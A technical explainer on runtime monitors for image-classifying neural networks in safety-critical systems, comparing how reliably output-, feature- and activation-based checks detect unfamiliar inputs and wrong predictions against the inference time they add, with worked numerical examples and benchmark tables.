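# Runtime monitoring of neural networks: added inference time against reliability of error detection

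## What a runtime monitor checks, and how its time and reliability are measured

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a neural network while the network is in use. For each input, it either accepts the network's prediction or raises an alarm. After an alarm, the rest of the system relies on a fallback such as a human driver, a second sensor or an emergency stop. Most of the research concerns networks that interpret images for cars, aircraft, drones and medical equipment, where a wrong prediction can injure someone.

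Networks still need such checks after testing before deployment, for reasons given in the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024). Nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian is in pixels, so engineers train these networks from examples and have no specification to test them against. There are also far too many possible images to test, and a network can be wrong with high confidence.

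According to the survey, a good monitor keeps the system out of dangerous states, leaves it available for its work, and stays within the available time and hardware. These goals conflict. For example, a monitor that rejects every prediction lets no error through but makes the network useless. Similarly, a monitor that runs the network fifty times on each image may catch more errors than a simpler one but deliver its result too late. The computation needed also grows with the number of checks. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) expect that monitoring every requirement at every point in a system's data flow would take significant computation, and they advise engineers to monitor only the points where they have identified a threat.

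### From an input to a decision

A neural network is a chain of layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these values by its weights (numbers fixed during training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. One computation from the network's input to its output is called a forward pass.

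The activations of a late layer are called the features, often several hundred numbers that summarise the image in terms useful for the task. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to one. If a network distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks and its logits for an image are 4, 2 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

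Ferreira and colleagues caution that softmax is only a normalisation, and that its values, which people often read as probabilities, tend to be overconfident. In the example, the values must sum to one over the network's three classes, so the network also scores a photograph of a frog as part cat, part dog and part truck, and may give cat 87%.

A monitor computes a score from the input, the activations or the output, and compares the score with a threshold. Take one minus the highest softmax value as the measure of suspicion. The image above scores 0.13, and with a threshold of 0.3 the monitor accepts the prediction. An image whose highest softmax value is 0.6 scores 0.4, and the monitor rejects it. Other monitors have far more elaborate scores, but nearly all end in this comparison. (Some researchers score confidence in place of suspicion, and then low scores lead to rejection.)

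### What there is to detect

Four different things can make a prediction untrustworthy, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

The system may be operating outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its designers intended it for. For a network that locates runways during landing, the ODD may require clear daylight and a position within a certain cone of approach.

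The input may also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several ways this happens. In novelty, the object belongs to none of the network's classes, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. In covariate shift, the content is familiar but fog, night or a noisy sensor has changed the image. In semantic shift, known classes appear in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the network was trained on summer images. A malicious person can also alter an input slightly to cause an error, which is called an adversarial attack.

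The third thing to detect is a wrong prediction, whatever the input looks like. The fourth is faulty computation. If a bit in memory flips or someone alters a weight, the device computes a slightly different function from the one its developers tested, so it may give a wrong answer even when the input is ordinary and the intact network would have been right.

Much of the literature uses out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a stand-in for detecting wrong predictions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue against this, partly because the border of the training distribution is unclear. When they brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The step at which the images become OOD is a matter of choice. A monitor that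 rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

Their other reason, which would hold even if the border were sharp, is that networks also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and nothing else, for two networks and 27 OOD datasets, and counted how many wrong predictions it caught. The median share caught was below 93% for novelty, the most favourable case, and lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. To see why a perfect detector misses errors, suppose that a network is right on 73% of familiar images and receives 100 familiar images and 100 novel ones. It gets all 100 novel images wrong, because the right class is not available, and 27 of the familiar ones. The detector catches only the 100 errors on novel images, or 79% of the 127 errors.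 The networks in the experiment were small by present standards, but the two kinds of error also stayed distinct in a 2026 test on runway images, where monitors that read the input and monitors that read the network caught largely different errors.

### ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors

That test comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which sorts monitors into three groups. An ODD monitor checks whether the stated operating conditions hold, usually by fixed rules and often with data from other sensors, such as the aircraft's position. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify and certify them. An OOD monitor compares the input, or data recorded along with it, with the training data; a simple one checks whether an image's brightness is in the usual range. An out-of-model-scope (OMS)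 monitor checks the network's intermediate activations or output for signs of failure.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given network is correct. A second network trained on the same data has a different scope and needs its own monitor. Dario and colleagues also count errors caused by development mistakes, physical hardware faults and adversarial attacks as out-of-model-scope (OMS), because these causes may not be visible in the input. But detecting a flipped bit requires different methods from detecting a confusing image, so it helps to treat faulty computation separately.

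By this division, many well-known "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, because they read the network's features, logits or softmax values. Dario and colleagues argue that an anomaly in such a signal can come from an unusual input or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and that the signal alone is not enough to tell which. This seems right, but almost everyone still calls these methods OOD detectors, and that name is used for them below.

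ODD and OOD monitors in the strict sense can run before the network or without it. OMS monitors have to wait until the forward pass reaches the layer they read, but they get that layer's activations without extra computation.

The terms OOD and OMS do not yet have settled meanings. Guérin and colleagues introduced them as two ways of evaluating a monitor, not two kinds of monitor. Any detector can be tested against the origin of the inputs (OOD) or the correctness of the predictions (OMS). Dario and colleagues still test OMS monitors against the correctness of the predictions, but add a design criterion based on what the monitor reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as "out-of-model-scope" if the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage relies on, regardless of whether the prediction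 is correct.

### Measures of reliability

Once the threshold is fixed, the monitor either catches or misses each bad case, and either accepts each good case or raises a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that concern bad cases. These figures must always be reported with a definition of a bad case, since a monitor that detects 90% of OOD inputs may detect a much smaller share of model errors.

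Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot one rate against the other for all thresholds and report the area under this curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a score that separates the cases perfectly.

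A high AUROC means that a good threshold probably exists, but it does not identify that threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with ODIN, an OOD detector based on softmax values, on a network trained on CIFAR10. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.90 on images of house numbers, which many would call good. But it let through 51% of them when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar images. A deployed monitor uses one threshold for all kinds of unfamiliar images, and the same threshold let through only 4% of another unfamiliar set.

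Papers therefore often add a figure at a fixed operating point. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of good cases that the monitor rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the bad ones. Its usual abbreviation, FPR95, has a second meaning, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, gives as the common one. This is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar inputs. The second figure measures misses rather than false alarms, and neither figure can be computed from the other without the full curve. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies of outlier detection cite one another while switching between the two meanings without notice.

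Researchers have studied how to choose the threshold much less than how to compute the score. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors of image classifiers, each against nine kinds of threat, and set the threshold on different collections of data. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the threat that the monitor would later face, which can't be guaranteed in real use. When that threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary data alone worked better than adding a pool of other, generic threats. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, did worse than a tuned one on measures that balance misses against false alarms. Published detection rates may therefore somewhat overstate how well monitors detect errors on unforeseen inputs. The experiments used small, older classifiers, but false alarms remain a problem in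 more recent work. Dario and colleagues judged in 2026 that current monitors still leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

A monitor's effect on the system depends on how often the network errs as well as on the monitor's own rates. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures of this effect in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains despite it, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses because of it. In the general form, one estimates how safe and how productive the system will be after each prediction, with and without the monitor, and averages the difference over all inputs. Safety gain and residual hazard then add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network.

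Dario and colleagues use a simpler form, in which all errors count equally and each input stands alone. With *n* inputs in total:

- safety gain = errors caught / *n*
- residual hazard = errors missed / *n*
- availability cost = false alarms / *n*

### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs and gets 5% of them wrong. If its monitor has a detection rate of 80% for model errors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor catches 400 of the 500 errors and misses 100. It also raises false alarms on 475 of the 9,500 correct predictions.

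| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| No alarm | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The precision is 400/875, or 46%, so more than half of the alarms are false. The monitor rejects only 5% of correct predictions, but correct predictions are nineteen times as common as wrong ones. Precision falls further as the network becomes more accurate. If the network erred on only 1% of the inputs, the same monitor would catch 80 errors and raise 495 false alarms, for a precision of 14%.

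The safety gain is 400/10,000 = 0.04, the residual hazard is 0.01 and the availability cost is 0.0475. The first two sum to the network's error rate, 0.05. The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the error rate (0.04/0.05 = 80%), and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions (0.0475/0.95 = 5%). Of the 9,125 predictions that the monitor accepts, 100 (1.1%) are wrong, compared with 5% without the monitor.

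A positive safety gain alone proves little, since rejecting predictions at random also produces one. Rejecting 875 of these inputs at random would catch about 44 errors and raise about 831 false alarms. In a 2022 classification experiment, Guerin and colleagues reported a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154 for a monitor that used the features of a small network. These figures imply that the monitor caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct predictions, which is no better than chance. The experiment was meant to demonstrate the measures, and the monitor was deliberately simple. In 2026, a feature-based monitor by Dario and colleagues beat chance on uncorrupted runway images.

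Counting all errors equally is a strong assumption. Guerin and colleagues note that a car that reads a 30 speed limit as 20 is in much less danger than one that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. They also show that counting errors equally can give a misleading picture of how a monitor performs on the road. They tested a monitored pedestrian detector in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. Measured image by image, the monitor did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time during which the car was moving by 80%. Part of that loss arose because any alarm stopped the car at once and ended the drive. Still, one false alarm in a long series of images can interrupt driving for much longer than the duration of one image. The three measures have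 since come into wider use, for instance in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), but their values depend on such assumptions about the system, so values from one application do not apply to another.

### Measures of time

A monitor's added inference time is naturally expressed as an overhead ratio, which is the added time divided by the time of one forward pass of the unmonitored network. If a forward pass takes 10 ms and the check adds 1 ms, the ratio is 0.1. If the check consists of four more forward passes, the ratio is about 4. Both times must come from the same device under the same conditions, with a timer that waits for the processor to finish. The ratio also depends on the network, so the same 1 ms check has a ratio of 1 on a smaller network whose forward pass takes 1 ms.

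Some authors report monitoring time as a share of the total time instead of as a ratio to the forward pass. If the forward pass takes time *f* and monitoring adds time *m*, the share is *s* = *m*/(*f* + *m*), and the overhead ratio is *m*/*f* = *s*/(1 − *s*). The difference hardly matters at a share of 10%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.11, but a share of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 1, and a share of 80% to a ratio of 4.

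For the system as a whole, latency is the time from the arrival of an input to its result, and throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. Processors often handle many inputs at once more efficiently than one at a time, so batching can raise throughput, but it can also lengthen latency. Suppose a device needs 10 ms for a single image and 40 ms for a batch of 32. Batching raises throughput from 100 images per second to 800, but no image has a result until 40 ms have passed, and the first to arrive must also wait for the other 31. Throughput is the main concern when a data centre sorts stored photographs, but latency matters in a car that may have to brake. A monitor that adds little time per image in large batches may therefore add a significant delay in the car.

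Time and reliability can be combined by calculating the checking time per error caught. In the example above, with an overhead ratio of 0.1, checking 10,000 inputs takes as long as 1,000 forward passes. The monitor catches 400 errors, so the checking time per error caught is 2.5 forward passes. In general, this figure is the overhead ratio divided by the product of the error rate and the detection rate. For a check with a ratio of 4 and the same detection rate, it is 100 forward passes, and it would be 1,000 if the network made a tenth as many errors. Whether this is too much depends on how much harm an error does. A deadline can rule out a check regardless of how many errors it catches. A camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves 33 ms for each if the system handles them one after another. A network that takes 10 ms per image needs 11 ms with a ratio of 0.1. With a ratio of 4, it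 needs 50 ms and falls behind.

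## Scores computed from the network's output and features

The checks that add the least computation reuse the features, logits and softmax values that the forward pass has already produced. They leave the network unchanged, and most need far less than 1% of the arithmetic of a forward pass.

In the formulas below, *h* is the list of features and *z*₁, *z*₂, … are the logits. The last layer computes *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* holds the weights and *b* holds one constant per class.

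### Scores from the logits

Three common scores need only the logits:

- maximum softmax probability = max*ₖ* exp(*zₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*)
- maximum logit = max*ₖ* *zₖ*
- energy score = log Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*)

In each case a low value is suspicious. (Papers usually define the energy as the negative of the last formula, so that high energy is suspicious.)

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between the logits. For the cat in the earlier example, it is 0.87 with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and it would still be 0.87 with logits of 14, 12 and 10. The maximum logit would rise from 4 to 14, and the energy score from 4.14 to 14.14. The features that a network has learned for its own classes tend to respond weakly to an unfamiliar object, which lowers all the logits together. The maximum logit and the energy score fall as a result, but the maximum softmax probability does not reflect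 this shared drop.

The opposite problem arises with an image that strongly resembles two known classes. If the logits are 10, 10 and 0, the maximum softmax probability is 0.50, which correctly indicates that the prediction may be wrong. But the maximum logit is 10, so the image looks much safer by that score than the ordinary cat with a logit of 4. Roughly speaking, the maximum logit and the energy score measure how much an image resembles anything familiar, while the maximum softmax probability measures how clearly one class stands out from the rest.

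The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes (6.9 for 1,000 classes), and by very little when one logit is much larger than the others. In practice, the two scores perform similarly.

### ReAct and ViM

Some unfamiliar inputs produce a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits. ReAct reduces this effect by replacing each feature *hᵢ* with min(*hᵢ*, *c*), where the limit *c* is based on activations from familiar inputs. It then recomputes the logits from the clipped features and takes their energy score. Clipping has little effect on familiar inputs because few of their features exceed the limit.

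ViM (virtual-logit matching) looks for information in the features that the logits leave out. The features of familiar images vary mostly along certain directions, which engineers find beforehand by a principal component analysis of the training features. For a new input, ViM splits the centred features into a part along these directions and a remainder *r*. It multiplies the length of *r* by a constant α, chosen so that the result has the typical size of a maximum logit, and treats it as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class:

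suspicion = exp(α‖*r*‖) / (exp(α‖*r*‖) + Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*))

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a virtual logit of 1 gives a suspicion score of 0.04, and a virtual logit of 4 gives 0.46.

### Distances in feature space

Two other scores ignore the logits and measure how far the features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score summarises the training features by a mean μ*c* for each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The matrix describes how much the features vary in each direction around their class mean. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

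suspicion = min*c* (*h* − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ*c*)

The inverse matrix rescales distance by the usual spread. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first gives (5/1)² = 25, while the same deviation in the second gives (5/10)² = 0.25. (The original detector of 2018 also perturbs the input, as ODIN does, which takes further passes through the network.)

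The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input's feature list to the *k*-th closest stored training feature list, after scaling each list to length 1. Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between these scores. The Mahalanobis score needs only a compact summary, but it assumes that the classes form elliptical clouds of the same shape, which may not hold in a deep network. The nearest-neighbour score makes no such assumption, but its memory and computation grow with the number of stored images.

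### Counting the added operations

ResNet-18 is a small and widely used image classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it needs about 1.8 billion multiply-adds per forward pass and produces 512 features. (A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum.)

The Mahalanobis score takes about 0.8 million multiply-adds per image, or 0.04% of the forward pass, if the program uses the shared covariance to do the matrix multiplication only once. Multiplying the features by a 512 × 512 matrix takes about 262,000 multiply-adds, and comparing the result with 1,000 class means takes another 512,000. A program that evaluates the formula separately for each class repeats the matrix multiplication 1,000 times and needs about 262 million multiply-adds, or 15% of the forward pass, to get the same score.

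An exact neighbour search compares the input with every stored feature vector. Because all the vectors have length 1, ranking the distances takes one 512-term dot product per vector, and 1.28 million × 512 is about 655 million multiply-adds, or 36% of the forward pass. If engineers store a random 1% of the training images, the search takes only 6.6 million, or about 0.4%. The smaller set may detect fewer errors, so they have to test it again.

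| Score | Added multiply-adds | Share of forward pass | Data to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy | almost none (up to 1,000 exponentials) | about 0% | none |
| ViM | up to 0.26 million | up to 0.015% | up to 1 MB |
| ReAct | 0.51 million | 0.03% | one limit |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.8 million | 0.04% | 3 MB |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of images | 6.6 million | 0.4% | 26 MB |
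| Nearest neighbour, all images | 655 million | 36% | 2.6 GB |

The storage figures assume four bytes per number.

### Why operation counts can mispredict time

Fetching numbers from memory often takes a processor longer than multiplying them. ResNet-18 performs 1.8 billion multiply-adds with about 11.7 million weights, using each weight about 150 times on average as its filters slide over the image. An exact neighbour search uses each stored number only once per image, so it reads 56 times as many stored numbers as the network while performing about a third as many multiply-adds. On a device whose memory delivers 25 GB per second, reading the 2.6 GB record takes over 100 ms, however fast the processor multiplies. A board with 2 GB of memory cannot hold the record. Batching lets the device compare each fetched list with many images, but it helps little where latency matters.

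The overhead also depends on the software. A graphics processor (GPU) greatly speeds up the forward pass, but some published detectors call routines from general numerical libraries that run only on the main processor. Suppose a check takes 0.5 ms on the main processor, and the forward pass takes 50 ms there and 2 ms on the GPU. Moving only the network to the GPU raises the overhead ratio from 0.01 to 0.25. Copying data between the two processors may add more time. Even on the GPU, each routine takes a fixed time to start, which can exceed the computing time when a score needs only a few thousand arithmetic operations.

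The percentages above are therefore closer to lower bounds than to forecasts, but they show which checks could add almost no inference time if implemented well.

### How well the scores detect OOD inputs

Most recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code base. It separates near-OOD images, whose classes resemble those in the training data, from far-OOD images, such as close-ups of textures. Yahiaoui and colleagues tabulate the average AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images, using networks trained on ImageNet or on a subset of 200 of its classes.

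| Score | ResNet-18, 200 classes (near / far) | ResNet-50, 1,000 classes (near / far) | ViT-B/16, 1,000 classes (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.735 / 0.860 |
| Maximum logit | 0.829 / 0.911 | 0.765 / 0.896 | 0.683 / 0.835 |
| Energy | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.624 / 0.790 |
| ReAct | 0.819 / 0.923 | 0.774 / 0.937 | 0.693 / 0.857 |
| ViM | 0.787 / 0.913 | 0.721 / 0.927 | 0.770 / 0.928 |
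| Mahalanobis | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.742 | 0.790 / 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 | 0.741 / 0.908 |

The paper is from 2026, but the two ResNets are convolutional networks of a 2016 design, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a 2021 design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The values for these seven scores appear to come from OpenOOD's public leaderboard rather than from new runs.

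The best score depends on the network. On near-OOD images, Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance with ResNet-50 but is the best of the seven scores with the transformer, while the energy score drops from 0.759 with ResNet-50 to 0.624 with the transformer. ReAct improves on plain energy for far-OOD images with all three networks, but with the transformer it does no better than the maximum softmax probability. A relative version of the Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all classes, performs much better with ResNet-50 (0.770 for near-OOD images) and needs only one more matrix product.

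Near-OOD images remain hard for all of these scores. With ResNet-50, a threshold that detects 95% of them also rejects 66% to 85% of familiar images, depending on the score. Newer methods help somewhat. SCALE, which is related to ReAct but rescales the features instead of clipping them, reaches 0.814 for near-OOD and 0.965 for far-OOD images on ResNet-50. The 2026 method of Yahiaoui and colleagues reaches 0.823 for near-OOD images on the transformer.

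A score that does well on one ResNet-50 may do badly on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. OOD detection tended to improve with network accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly above that. The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone.

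Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to detectors relying on quirks of the standard network. ReAct and SCALE depend on unusually large activations, which change under modern training methods that mix images or soften the labels. Distance scores varied less. A benchmark rank is therefore only a weak reason to choose a detector for a network trained differently, and engineers should measure the candidates on their own network.

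### Whether an OOD score finds model errors

All of these figures concern unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor is usually meant to stop wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues, who found that a simulated perfect OOD detector missed many errors, also asked whether OOD benchmarks at least rank real monitors correctly. They reused the simulation's two network designs and 27 OOD datasets, which made 54 scenarios. There were nine OOD datasets for each of three collections of small familiar images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the house numbers of SVHN).

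In each scenario, Guérin and colleagues scored six monitors once on finding OOD inputs and once on finding errors. The monitors were the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, each of these with ReAct, the Mahalanobis score, and a monitor that records the range of each feature during training. The two rankings differed. The range monitor caught clearly the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest on errors. They set each threshold at its best value in hindsight, so the comparison is weak evidence of the rates a deployed monitor would achieve.

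They also concluded that an error monitor should not be fitted to training images that the network misclassifies, because these are often outliers that enlarge the region that the monitor accepts. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but removing such images raised the share of errors caught by a simple range monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost the same precision. They did not test this for the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores, where the same reasoning would seem to apply.

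Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test the same year in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They object that OOD benchmarks reward a detector for accepting familiar images that the network misclassifies. Their measure averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all possible thresholds. Suppose a score ranks four predictions from most to least trustworthy, and only the third is wrong. Accepting one, two, three or four of them gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If the wrong prediction ranks last, the average is 0.06. A lower average is better, and either a more accurate network or a better score can lower it.

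The study covered six image collections, including tissue slides and wildlife photographs, with both small convolutional networks and vision transformers. The test images included ordinary ones, corrupted ones, unseen subclasses of known classes (such as a new breed of a known animal) and entirely new classes. For a transformer trained on CIFAR100, the average error rates among accepted predictions were:

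| Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.42% | 2.35% | 2.14% |
| Corrupted | 6.90% | 7.90% | 8.34% |
| Unseen subclasses | 7.00% | 8.61% | 15.8% |
| New, similar classes (CIFAR10) | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New, dissimilar classes (SVHN) | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The values in the last two rows are high for every score because many of the test images have no right answer. Maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance bring small gains on new classes in three of the four comparisons, but they do worse on every other kind of image, in one case by a factor of more than two. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the study's full range of conditions. These baselines were the plain score and an average over 50 randomised passes, which adds considerable inference time. The methods developed for OOD detection outperformed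 the others mainly on dissimilar new classes.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding makes the softmax score look less reliable than it is in many comparisons. When the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the highest softmax value to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank such predictions. This happened for 82% of the images with the CIFAR10 transformer. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Small devices often compute in 16 bits, where a lead of about 8 is enough to cause this rounding. Converting the logits to 64 bits just before the softmax function, or dividing them all by a constant, prevents the problem with almost no extra computation.

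The networks in both 2022 studies were small or are now dated. Krumpl and colleagues later ran something close to a replication at ImageNet scale, although they mainly studied training methods. Across their 56 networks, they measured how well three scores separate correct predictions on familiar images from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.85 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.63 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.50, which is chance level, for Gram, a detector that checks correlations between activations in many layers. The three scores separated correct predictions from OOD images about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90.

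These figures can be used to calculate how the choice of task changes the ranking. The AUROC for a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose a network classifies 76 of 100 familiar images correctly and also receives some images of new classes, which it always misclassifies.

| Task | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbour | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the new-class images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
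| Find all errors, with 100 new-class images | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Find all errors, with 10 new-class images | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The order reverses completely. The softmax score comes last on the OOD task because it also flags the 24 familiar images that the network gets wrong. The OOD task counts those alarms as false, but they are correct for an error monitor. The gap widens as new classes become rarer, since a larger share of the errors then occurs on familiar images. This calculation treats averages over 56 networks and several kinds of OOD image as if they described one network, so only the pattern should be taken seriously.

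Later work on monitoring has mostly accepted the criticism. Dang and colleagues adopted wrong predictions as the detection target in 2024, though they share an author with the original paper. In 2026, Dario and colleagues called OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy" for model errors. OOD detection is the best proxy where new classes are common and the network rarely errs on familiar ones. A system that faces errors on both new and familiar classes can combine the softmax score with a Mahalanobis distance, which adds about 0.04% more arithmetic on ResNet-18. But if either score can raise the alarm and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%.

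## Comparing neuron activations with a record from training

Another family of monitors records which activations occurred in training and raises an alarm when a new input produces activations outside the record. The forward pass already computes the activations, so the monitor only has to look them up in the record. Most of these monitors output yes or no instead of a score, and engineers adjust their sensitivity by making the record coarser or finer. This family includes the range monitor that caught the largest share of errors in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues.

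### On/off patterns

The simplest record stores only whether each neuron is on or off. In a ReLU network, a neuron is on if its activation is positive and off if it is zero, so a layer of 40 neurons produces a pattern of 40 bits. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through the trained network again and stored the patterns of all correctly classified images, separately for each class. In use, the monitor checks whether a new input's pattern is in the set for the predicted class.

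Forty bits allow about a trillion patterns, so even ordinary inputs often produce one that never occurred in training. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If the record contains only 1011, the monitor accepts 1001 with γ = 1 but not with γ = 0. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern covers 41 patterns, including itself, at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2.

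Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one neuron at a time until it reaches "recorded" or "not recorded". A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. The diagram can grow very large, and they put the practical limit at about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

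They tested the monitor on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small network that misclassified 1.19% of the test images. The shares they report imply these figures per 10,000 images, 119 of which the network got wrong:

| Tolerance γ | Errors caught | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 684 | 69% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 44 | 157 | 37% | 1.6% | 22% |
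| 2 | 19 | 41 | 16% | 0.4% | 32% |

Each one-step increase in the tolerance γ removes most of the false alarms but also about half of the detections. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector, because an alarm always means that the pattern is outside the record. An alarm does guarantee this, but not that the prediction is wrong. With γ = 0, 89% of the alarms were for correct predictions.

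### Boxes of minimum and maximum values

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron for each class. These intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor raises an alarm if any activation falls outside its interval. Boxes work with any activation function, and the memory needed to store them does not depend on the number of training images.

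One box per class can contain a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the training images of a class into clusters with similar activations and make a box for each cluster. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two neurons and four correctly classified images of one class:

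| Cluster | Activations in training | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.078, 0.062) and (0.222, 0.162) | 0.078 to 0.222 | 0.062 to 0.162 |
| B | (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71) | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |

Suppose the network assigns two new inputs to this class. The first produces the activations (0.14, 0.13). Both values are within the ranges of box A, so the monitor accepts the prediction. The second produces (0.58, 0.56). Its first value is too high for box A and too low for box B, so the monitor rejects the prediction. A single box around all four training images would span 0.078 to 0.79 for the first value and 0.062 to 0.71 for the second, so the monitor would accept both inputs.

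Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space the clustering removes. They divide the single large box into a grid (the "resolution" in their title), with as many intervals per neuron as there are training images, and calculate the coverage, which is the fraction of cells that the small boxes touch. In the example, the grid has 4 × 4 = 16 cells and each of the two small boxes touches one, so the coverage is 2/16, or 0.125. A coverage near 1 would mean that clustering had removed little empty space.

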